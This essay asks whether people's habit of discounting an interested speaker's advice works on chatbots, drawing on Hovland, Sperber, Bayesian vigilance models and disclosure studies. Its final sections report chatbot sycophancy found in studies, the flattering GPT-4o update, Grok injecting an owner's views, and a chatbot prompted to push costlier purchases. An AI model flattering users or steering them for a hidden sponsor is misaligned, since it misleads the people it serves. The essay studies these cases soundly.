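# Whether people's checks on a speaker's motives work on conversational AI

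## How people judge a speaker's motives

A motive check is the adjustment a listener makes to a claim after considering what the speaker wants and stands to gain. Jurors make this adjustment when they hear a defendant's account, as do patients whose doctor takes payments from a drug company and shoppers dealing with salespeople. Philosophers have recommended motive checks for centuries, and psychologists have measured them since the 1940s, mostly with people or their publications as the speakers. Many people now also take advice from chatbots, which are conversational AI systems built on large language models. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text.

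When a broker recommends a credit card and earns a commission on every customer who signs up, most people discount his advice, though perhaps not entirely, since he may know a great deal about cards. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes an experiment on a similar case, in which American adults imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a card. They believed the recommendation less as the speaker's referral bonus rose from nothing to $1,000, and the bonus mattered less when they thought the speaker cared about them. A chatbot recommending the same card earns no bonus, but the company that runs it may have an arrangement with the bank, and the chatbot's answer could look the same either way.

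### Competence and benevolence

Listeners judge whether a speaker is knowledgeable and whether he means well. Carl Hovland, a psychologist at Yale, and his associates divided credibility into "expertness", the extent to which an audience takes the speaker to be a source of valid assertions, and "trustworthiness", the audience's confidence that he intends to pass on the assertions he considers most valid.

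In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) draw on evolution and the philosophy of language to make a similar division. They use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental processes by which people guard against misinformation from others. They argue that a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. They think the second condition causes most of the trouble. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, so it is usually reasonable to rely on their competence, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. A speaker wants to produce an effect on the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the true and relevant information the listener wants.

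Listeners judge a speaker's competence and benevolence, and both judgments vary with the occasion. Competence here means how likely the speaker is to know the truth about the matter, and benevolence means how much the listener's good governs the speaker's choice of words. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, even though her competence has not changed. Incentive means what the speaker, or whoever controls the speaker, gains if the listener believes or acts on the claim. Benevolence and incentive can conflict, as when a devoted friend collects a referral bonus.

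*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) is the classic study of how trust in a source affects persuasion. Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course four articles on current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, and attributed the same articles to different sources. Some students read the submarine article as the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others as the work of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had. Across the four topics, trusted sources moved opinion toward the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases and distrusted sources in 6.6%. The two groups did about equally well on a quiz about the facts, with 84.0% and 81.5% of answers correct, so students took in what distrusted sources told them even when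 they didn't accept the conclusions.

The gap between 23.0% and 6.6% can't be attributed to motive alone, because Oppenheimer and *Pravda* also differ in what they know about reactors. The study had no neutral source for comparison, so the gap could come from distrust lowering belief, trust raising it, or both. An earlier study by Hovland and two other colleagues came closer to isolating motive. Viewers of an Army orientation film who thought its purpose was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought its purpose was to inform. But as Hovland and Weiss point out, suspicious people may be harder to persuade in general.

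In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the students' own opinions mattered about as much as the name on the article. When a distrusted source agreed with what they already thought, they judged its conclusion justified in 51.2% of cases. When a trusted source argued for something they did not already believe, the figure was 50.0%. The effect of the name also disappeared after four weeks, as agreement with the trusted sources fell and agreement with the distrusted ones rose until the two were almost level. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with the source. Critics later objected that early experiments on this "sleeper effect" had never shown a significant rise in agreement with the distrusted source taken alone, only a difference between the two groups' changes. On either interpretation, the students' distrust of a source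 while reading made little difference a month later.

Children pay attention to a speaker's motives from an early age. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer the testimony of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. Children understood that what a known liar told them was false only at about four. Preferring benevolent speakers is apparently easier than working out what a malevolent speaker intends.

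### Checking the source and checking the content

Checking a speaker's motives is a form of vigilance toward the source, used to decide whom to believe. People can also be vigilant toward the content and ask whether a claim is believable, whoever makes it. A logical proof is sound and a contradiction is false no matter who states them. Most claims can't be settled by their content alone, and Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners test them for coherence with what they already believe. This takes little extra effort because understanding a remark already brings related beliefs to mind. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you notice at once that this conflicts with what you know about medical training. You then have to become less confident either in Lucy or that Gil is a doctor.

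The broker's pitch includes claims that call for each kind of check. The customer can compare "This card has no annual fee" with the printed terms, and once she has, his commission hardly matters. "This is the best card for you" is harder to test because it depends on knowledge of rival cards, which she came to him to get. She therefore has to rely on what she can tell about him.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 epistemology paper, describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. People can assess the issue themselves or assess the experts' reliability. Most philosophers who have worked on the problem chose the second, because experts' training gives them a large advantage over novices in judging the issue.

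### An old rule about witnesses

The rule that interest weakens testimony is much older than the psychological research on it. In *Of Miracles*, first published in 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that we suspect a report when the witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or protest too violently, or "have an interest in what they affirm". He thought we should be suspicious in these cases, as well as observing that we are, since a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown us that certain kinds of report usually match the facts, and that our trust should vary with that experience. On this view, a listener who meets a new kind of witness has little to go on, and may have to apply a rule learned from similar witnesses.

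The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out what the rule can do for a layperson facing two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
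- the experts' past track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for choosing between experts, though a novice can seldom get hold of them. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. If the novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other reason to prefer either, she is justified in trusting the unbiased one more.

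An interest can bias an expert's sincere opinion as well as give them a reason to lie, so even an honest speaker may warrant less trust. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The difference gives readers good reason to ask who paid for a study. They can't use it to work out how much less to trust any one study, because companies may also have chosen more promising drugs to sponsor.

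Goldman's rule works best when the two experts have different interests. It helps much less when a whole field shares a bias, because a novice may mistake the experts' agreement for independent support. For example, practitioners competing for funds may all overstate their evidence to outsiders, which a novice will find hard to detect.

### What sets the check going

Hume and Goldman describe a listener who is already weighing the testimony. In everyday conversation, something has to prompt a listener to start doing so, and psychologists disagree about how much prompting people need.

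Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people first accept what they hear and doubt it afterwards, if at all. Their participants read invented facts about Hopi vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Participants distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues think the choice of statements explains the result, since learning that a Monishna is not a star makes no difference to anyone. Other researchers later used statements whose falsity could matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

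Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as running at a low level alongside comprehension. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch each other a little, and pay more attention when somebody moves oddly. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. They also reject the idea that people become critical only when circumstances call for it, because somebody who was not already watching could hardly recognise those circumstances.

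Consumer researchers have concentrated on what happens once a listener notices an attempt to persuade them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. A customer who knows that brokers are paid on commission, and that "this offer ends today" is meant to hurry her, has persuasion knowledge. However much of it she has, it helps her only once she recognises that somebody is trying to persuade her.

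*Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports results that fit this account. The experiments compared people intent on avoiding losses with people intent on making gains. The two groups rated the brand alike when cues in an advertisement made a manipulative intent obvious and when the intent was not noticeable. Their ratings differed only between those extremes, where a wary temperament could affect them. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed that thinking about persuasion can also make people view both the persuader and the offer more favourably, when the persuader uses a credible tactic. A broker who invites his customer to compare the card with its rivals might benefit in this way.

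The two accounts are compatible. A listener can notice the sign of a sales pitch through low-level vigilance, then use persuasion knowledge to interpret it. Both steps require a sign, and *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that a conversation with a chatbot may not provide one. Users think of the exchange as help, the chatbot has no visible self-interest (though the organisation behind it may have plenty), and the usual clues to a persuader's goals and tactics may be missing. Maynard adds that features such as fluency, which he calls "honest non-signals", are real in a chatbot but do not carry the information they would in a person. He presents all this as a hypothesis, and the persuasion knowledge model makes it plausible.

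In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defended the view that speakers are honest largely because their hearers are on guard, which the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had disputed. If Sperber is right, a speaker is under less pressure to be honest when listeners fail to notice what the speaker stands to gain.

### From the broker to the chatbot

Judging whether the check works on a chatbot requires separating trust, which is an attitude toward a source, from reliance, which is acting on what the source says. A customer may distrust a broker but sign his form because she is tired of looking, while another may think highly of a chatbot and never apply for the credit card it recommends. Maynard notes a long record of operators in aviation and medicine over-relying on automated decision aids, failing to verify recommendations even when doing so would have been easy.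 Haste or habit could produce that behaviour without much trust in the machine. So a survey in which people say they distrust chatbots does not show whether they follow the advice. The credit-card experiment has a similar limit, because participants rated how good they thought the card was but did not have to apply for one.

Listeners can easily guess a broker's interest from his job. To check a chatbot's motives the same way, they would first have to identify an interest, which may belong to a company, sponsor or campaign that takes no visible part in the conversation.

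She would then have to judge correctly how that interest affects the advice. If the bank pays the company for every new customer, the company has a reason to recommend the card whether or not it suits her. But if the company gains only when the card benefits her, she has reason to trust the recommendation more. Participants in the *Rational vigilance* experiments did trust advice more when the speaker and listener shared the pay-off.

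Finally, she would have to discount the recommendation by the right amount. Ignoring the bank's payment would leave her too trusting, but rejecting the recommendation altogether could make her miss the best card available. Believing everything chatbots say a little less wouldn't be enough either, because she would still treat a chatbot with a paying sponsor exactly like one without.

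## How a listener should discount an interested speaker

A customer who knows that her broker earns a commission still has to decide how much to discount his advice. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) sets out what an ideal reasoner would do. In its Bayesian model, the listener starts with some degree of belief in a claim, then revises it by comparing how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false.

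### A model of mixed motives

The model extends the Rational Speech Acts framework, which describes how people get more from a remark than its literal meaning. A dog owner describing her pet will say "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal". Both are true, but a listener who took the second literally might picture an elephant. The speaker imagines such a literal listener and picks words that would give him the right belief. A more sophisticated listener then infers from those words what the speaker must have known.

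All this assumes that the speaker wants to help. Researchers who studied deception with similar models assumed that the speaker is purely an adversary. Oktar and colleagues allow any mixture of the two.

They begin with what the speaker cares about. If the listener takes some action, such as signing up for a credit card, she receives a reward R_L and the speaker receives a reward R_S. The speaker acts on a weighted average of the two:

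joint reward = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

The weight λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence from 0 to 1. At 1 the speaker considers only the listener's reward, and at 0 only his own. In a trial, a defendant gains from an acquittal whether or not he is guilty, so his R_S is large, while an eyewitness has almost nothing at stake.

For each thing he could say, the speaker then works out what a literal listener would do on hearing it and how much joint reward would follow. The higher the reward, the more likely he is to say it. The formula for this likelihood is exponential, and another number, β (beta), sets how reliably he picks the most rewarding remark.

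Finally, a vigilant listener infers R_L from the remark. For each possible value of R_L, she works out how probable the remark would have been, given the speaker's stake and benevolence, and combines that probability with what she believed beforehand. If she is unsure about his stake or benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

This reasoning produces an effect known as "explaining away". Drops on a window suggest rain. If you then notice that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely, even if somebody switches the sprinkler on at random, because the sprinkler already accounts for the drops. Similarly, a broker might have praised a card because it is good or because he earns a commission from it. Once the customer learns about the commission, his praise gives her less reason to think the card is good. This is true even if his reward is unrelated to hers, so she doesn't have to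 believe that his gain is her loss.

Oktar and colleagues simulated a listener choosing among three actions, each worth 0 or 1 to each party, after a speaker had told her that the first was worth 1. When she assumed the speaker was entirely selfish, her belief didn't change. They suggest this could help explain political polarisation, because partisans who think the other side's speakers care only about themselves can hear the same testimony as everyone else and learn nothing from it.

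### The discount in numbers

A simplified version with two possibilities shows how large the discount can be. Suppose that before the broker speaks, the customer gives a probability of 0.5 to the card being right for her. Count a good card as +1 and a bad one as −1. The chance that the broker recommends the card is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability) of

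4 × [λ × (±1) + (1 − λ) × stake]

The stake is 1 if he earns a commission and 0 if he doesn't. The 4 is an arbitrary value for β, so the results below illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate real behaviour.

A broker who cares equally about the customer and himself (λ = 0.5) and earns no commission recommends a good card with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.12. After hearing a recommendation, the customer's belief that the card is good is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. If he earns a commission, those probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.50, so her belief should rise only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or 0.66. He recommends good cards only slightly more often than before, but his advice is less informative because he now recommends half of the bad ones.

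The same calculation for other levels of benevolence, and for a speaker who would lose money by his recommendation (a stake of −1), gives these beliefs:

| Benevolence (λ) | No stake | Speaker gains | Speaker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A commission costs the fairly selfish broker nearly all his influence and costs a devoted friend very little.

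Often the customer can't tell whether a broker earns a commission. Suppose that one broker in five has a hidden one, and λ is again 0.5. Averaged over both kinds of broker, the probability of a recommendation is 0.90 if the card is good and 0.20 if it is bad, so after a recommendation she should put the probability that the card is good at 0.82. Brokers on commission recommend more often, so the recommendation also raises the chance that this broker is on commission from 20% to 27%. With what she knows, 0.82 is the best estimate she can make, though it is too high if the broker is on commission, when it should be 0.66, and too low otherwise.

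The top row of the table matters most for chatbots. When the speaker has no stake and doesn't care what happens to the customer (λ is 0), he has no reason to recommend a good card over a bad one. He is equally likely to recommend either, so her belief stays at 0.5. His lack of a stake rules out self-interest as an explanation for the recommendation, but this helps only if there is some reason to expect the recommendation to follow the truth.

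On this model, a speaker who wanted nothing would have no motive to mislead a listener, but also no motive to inform her. A user who thinks a chatbot wants nothing therefore doesn't yet have a reason to believe it. People believe a bathroom scale, which wants nothing, because its reading depends on their weight. A chatbot's recommendation is likewise informative if it depends on which card suits the user, perhaps because of how the company trained or instructed the chatbot. That dependence plays the role of λ and doesn't require the chatbot to have feelings. But the user needs evidence of it, and the absence of a commission is not evidence. She would also be wrong to set the stake at zero if the company has one, since that would leave her at 0.88 when 0.66 is correct.

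The example also assumes that the speaker knows which card is good. His competence affects the size of the discount. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars after hearing estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral parties, who differed in how much they knew about cars. The source's bias affected judgments more when the source was an expert. In the model that predicts this, the judge first adjusts an estimate for the source's bias and then gives the adjusted figure a weight. If she takes $500 off an estimate from the seller's friend and gives it a weight of 0.8 because he is a mechanic, the adjustment lowers her valuation by $400. If he knows little about engines and gets a weight of 0.2, it lowers her valuation by $100. Misjudging an expert's loyalties therefore distorts the valuation more,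 which is a reason to care about the motives behind a chatbot that seems to know a great deal.

### How closely people follow the model

Oktar and colleagues first tested their predictions on 77 American adults, using the credit-card story, and the predictions held. With a stranger, average ratings dropped below neutral. Participants apparently suspected that the card was worse than its rivals, a possibility the simulations had left out.

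The first experiment in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* repeated the test with 626 people and added decisions about a house recommended by an estate agent and a drug recommended by a doctor. Each participant judged 16 combinations of four speakers and four incentives. Participants also rated how much each speaker cared about them and how much each incentive would mean to the speaker, and the researchers used these ratings to generate the model's predictions.

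For the three decisions taken together, as for the credit card alone, incentives lowered belief and benevolence softened the effect. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for drugs. Individuals were less predictable, with an average correlation of 0.60.

These figures are high, but many other rules would also predict that belief falls with incentives and rises with benevolence. The researchers tried a simple one, in which the listener subtracts the speaker's incentive from his benevolence. It did as well as the Bayesian model, explaining 31.9% of the variation in ratings against 31.7%. The Bayesian model did better only at predicting how much each increase in the incentive would matter for each speaker. A stranger might mislead you for $10 and a friend probably wouldn't, but the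 subtraction rule lowers belief in both by the same amount. Still, the first experiment on its own gives little reason to think that people do anything more complicated than subtract.

In the second experiment, with 555 people, speaker and listener gained together, so the two accounts made conflicting predictions. The person recommending the card now split the bonus equally with the new customer. Estate agents earned high commissions on good houses that the owners had to sell urgently, at steep discounts. Drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Under the subtraction rule, a bigger incentive should still have lowered belief, but participants believed the advice more when the incentive was bigger.

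The Bayesian model predicts this. In the two-option example, suppose the broker gains 1 if the card is good for the customer and loses 1 if it is bad. Even a completely selfish broker then recommends cards exactly as an altruist would, so the customer's belief should rise to 0.98. In the experiment, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96 for all three decisions. The subtraction rule's predictions correlated negatively with the ratings, at −0.59 for cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for drugs.

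A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have done well in the second experiment but failed in the first. The paper acknowledges that people may keep several simple rules and choose one to suit the situation. If so, they are still reading the situation correctly, because choosing the right rule requires noticing whose interests align.

The experimenters gave them a lot of help with that. Before the second experiment's main questions they explained the shared pay-offs, asked whether the speaker's bonus would benefit the participant, corrected wrong answers and explained again. They then left out 83 people who had not understood. In both experiments participants also saw the different incentives alongside one another, which makes it hard to miss what is supposed to matter. The results show that people can use an incentive sensibly once somebody has described it to them.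 They don't show that people would find out about it unaided. (Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) have since examined whether language models are vigilant in the same way when they are the listeners.)

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Outside the laboratory, the usual way to tell people about an adviser's incentive is to make the adviser disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found that disclosure was the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest, from accounting to finance. If listeners discounted as the model prescribes, disclosure ought to help them.

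Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave listeners worse off. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment. In it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

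Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and the others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Half of the second group's reports disclosed this incentive in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

| What earned the adviser more | Average suggestion | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, with notice | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
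| High estimates, no notice | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, with notice | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

The notice made the advice worse. Advisers also gave the experimenters their own private estimates, and their suggestions exceeded these by $3.32 without the notice and $7.10 with it. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect estimators to discount the advice. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate, since the estimator has had fair warning.

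Estimators who read the notice discounted the advice, but by too little. They discounted it by about $4 more than estimators whose advisers wanted accuracy, but the suggestions they read were almost $8 higher. They made larger errors than estimators whose advisers had the same conflict but disclosed nothing. They also earned less, $1.25 a round against $1.59. The difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the extra discounting missed it by more.

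The average estimate with the notice, $18.14, came within two cents of the jars' average value of $18.16 only because inflated advice happened to offset students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were widely scattered around the average. Cain recognises that an estimator who sensibly distrusted a high suggestion could end up further from the truth. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about advisers than about listeners.

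It also exposes a gap in the Bayesian model, which assumes the speaker expects the listener to take him at his word. The advisers in the coin experiment could see the notice on their own reports, so they had good reason to expect suspicion. A listener facing such an adviser has to correct for his incentive and also for his attempt to offset that correction.

People discount too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from somebody trying to get an artificially high answer from them, and others read that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers in both cases, and the warnings made no significant difference. Cain also points out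 that people tend to think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, although much of the resulting bias is unconscious. A patient who is sure that her doctor is honest may therefore see nothing to correct. Many people accept that payments affect doctors in general but can't imagine that payments affect their own doctor.

Cain ran another experiment to address the weaknesses of the coin experiment, this time with 261 people and the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had a photograph, a map and detailed information about each house, and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) then looked more closely at strategic exaggeration and moral licensing in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

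In 2019 Sunita Sah published a replication of the 2011 paper's main experiment on advisers. Advisers again gave more biased advice about house prices when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. A replication database lists Cain and colleagues' study as successfully replicated on this basis. Like the original study, Sah's replication found little or no effect of disclosure on listeners. Disclosure did not reliably make them discount the advice more, raise their estimates or make them less accurate. But when she combined the results of the two studies, listeners earned less money with disclosure than without it.

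In the credit-card experiments, people responded to incentives almost exactly as the model predicts, but here a plain statement of the incentive hardly changed what they did. The reason may be that the tasks differ. Rating a card on a seven-point scale mostly requires knowing which direction to move in, while correcting an adviser's price for a house requires knowing how many dollars to take off, and a disclosure doesn't help with that.

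Researchers disagree about how widely disclosure causes harm. Cain and colleagues themselves cautioned in 2005 that the harm was not a general result, as quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor's bias may be mild and sincere, which makes it harder for patients to recognize. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* used coin jars again and let advisers build up a reputation. Concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice, but only when advisers did not have to disclose their conflict of interest.

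People also seem to have trouble with deliberately misleading sources in tasks that don't involve money or numerical advice. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. A guesser who assumes that the person giving clues knows the answer and wants to help can learn a lot from very few clues. The researchers found limits to how well people reasoned when the clues were random or meant to mislead.

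Knowing about a speaker's interest can still help. Oktar and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which people who learned that a scientist was linked to a lobby interpreted his misleading evidence more accurately. The disclosure evidently prompted some of them to examine the evidence more closely, which differs from discounting it by a fixed amount.

Disclosure may even lead people to rely on advice more while trusting it less. Cain suggests that a client who learns what her adviser stands to gain may feel obliged to help him get it, and experiments by Sah and others in 2013 found that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice but increase the pressure they felt to follow it. Disclosure experiments with chatbots have to test separately whether anyone feels that pressure when the adviser is a machine.

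### Speaking against one's own interest

Some speakers stand to lose by what they say. Suppose a rival bank pays the broker, so he gives up money whenever a customer takes the card he recommends. If λ is 0.5, he will recommend a good card half the time and a bad one about 2% of the time. His interest can't explain the recommendation, so the card's quality has to. The customer's belief that the card is good should therefore rise to 0.97, compared with 0.88 if the broker had no stake.

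Persuasion researchers found the effect long before anyone wrote down this model. In the classic 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts. In 1978, Alice Eagly and colleagues supported the explanation that listeners who know what pressures a speaker is under ask why he took his position, and accept it more readily when those pressures would have pushed him the other way. Cain cites similar evidence from finance, a 2005 study in which managers who released bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least in the short term.

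The criminal's audience may have been responding to his competence as well as his apparent sincerity, since he may know more than most people about what deters crime. In the managers' case, investors who know that candour earns trust have to wonder whether a manager is being candid to earn it.

Admitting a conflict of interest can look like speaking against one's interest, even when the advice serves that interest. Cain imagines a doctor who tells her patient that the maker of the drug she is prescribing funds her research. The patient may conclude that she is unusually open, or that she is an expert on the drug, and trust her more. In the two-option example, learning about the stake should reduce his belief from 0.88 to 0.66. But if her openness persuades him that her benevolence is 0.8 rather than 0.5, his belief rises to 0.92. That rise could be reasonable if she chose to tell him, but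 not if the law required her to, because a required admission isn't evidence of how much she cares.

A chatbot can gain credibility by speaking against its operator's interest only if the user knows what the operator stands to lose. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a competitor has a cheaper flight, she has good reason to believe it, because the airline could lose the sale. She wouldn't have that reason if the competitor were paying the airline for referrals.

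## Whose interests a chatbot's answers can serve

An airline chatbot's recommendation may serve the airline, the company that trained the chatbot's language model, or an advertiser who pays either of them. Some philosophers would add the chatbot itself, while others think it makes no sense to ask what a chatbot wants.

### Instrument, mouthpiece or speaker

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) treats chatbots as instruments that produce sentences without vouching for them. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim is an action only a moral agent can perform. Nearly everyone agrees that machines are not moral agents and can't bear responsibility for what they produce. A chatbot's sentence therefore can't give us a reason to believe something the way a person's word does. Monti similarly calls chatbots "linguistic machines" that influence users' decisions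 one-sidedly because they are not real partners in a conversation.

An instrument has no motives, but its owner may, as when a butcher sets his scale to read heavy.

Other philosophers regard the chatbot as a mouthpiece for whoever owns or deploys it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, attributes versions of this view to Nickel, to Green and Michel, and to Butlin and Viebahn. The view is attractive mainly because it assigns responsibility to somebody who can bear it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that language models can't make assertions themselves, partly because nobody can sanction them for breaking the rules of assertion, but that people can use them to make assertions by proxy.

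Courts have reasoned in much the same way. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and MacCarthy, in *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues from this case that chatbots should be treated as if they were agents of the company. DLA Piper (2026) describes a German case about a beauty clinic whose chatbot allegedly told consumers, falsely, that its two doctors were specialists in aesthetic surgery. The court held the doctors, who run the company, responsible for the chatbot's statements, whatever data it was trained on. The Prindle Institute (2026) contrasts Google, which argued that its AI was not the kind of thing that is responsible for its output, with Character Technologies, which claimed in a 2025 US case that its chatbot's output was free speech, a claim the court did not accept.

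Löhr thinks an owner can't fully stand in for the chatbot, because the commitments people make in speech hold between the particular parties to a conversation. Air Canada took no part in the exchange with its passenger and never meant to offer the refund. He concludes that the chatbot itself seems to be responsible. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

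In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find strong arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. People question chatbots, challenge their answers and act on them, much as they do with human speakers, but chatbots may lack the mental states and accountability that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne propose calling chatbots "proto-assertors", which places them somewhere between a speaker and a mere instrument.

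A system could make assertions without having goals, so the claim that it has goals needs a separate argument. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents built on language models have beliefs and desires, because leading theories define these by the role they play in producing behaviour. If a system keeps taking steps toward an outcome and finds another route when you block the first, saying that it wants the outcome is useful because it lets you predict what the system will do next.

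A listener can check a chatbot's motives even while philosophers disagree. In Oktar and colleagues' model, she needs to know how a recommendation would change if the speaker's gain changed, and researchers can measure that in a chatbot whether or not it has a mind. The disagreement does affect which influences she should check. If she thinks of the chatbot as its deployer's mouthpiece, she will ask what the deployer gains and may miss tendencies the language model acquired in training.

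### Training for approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers that people like. In a common version of the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that this second model rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. This is one cause of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

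Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in five chatbots in 2023. For example, the chatbots often apologised for correct answers when a user questioned them. In the preference data the researchers analysed, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

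Also in 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of its users' correct opinions and 60% of their mistaken ones. A user who thinks her opinion is 50% likely to be correct should raise that estimate only to 60% when the chatbot agrees. Looking for a sponsor might not reveal the bias, because nobody needs to gain from her particular mistake. The developer gains only indirectly, if people come back to a chatbot that approves of them.

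### An owner's views in the answers

The best-documented case of an owner's influence involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of Musk's social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. Musk had promoted such claims himself. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

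Two months later, the programmer Simon Willison asked a new version, Grok 4, for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The log Grok displayed as it worked included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and doubted that anyone had intended it. xAI said that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk might have said. The company then changed the prompt.

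The mouthpiece view fits the first episode well, since a written instruction put the topic into Grok's answers. It fits the second less well because, according to xAI, nobody had told Grok to follow Musk's opinions. A user asking about a war could still have received an answer that depended on them.

### A deploying business's instructions

A business that puts a chatbot on its website often uses another company's model and adds its own system prompt, which customers don't normally see. Zac and Gal tested how such a prompt affects spending. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some participants used ordinary online search, some used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. People in the last group spent over €1 more on average than those who used ordinary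 search, and the clothes they bought had no better ratings.

Participants who used the standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also spent more than those who searched, although these chatbots had not been instructed to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands over best sellers. A shopper could therefore correctly conclude that the chatbot had no instruction to sell her expensive products and still spend more than she would have by searching.

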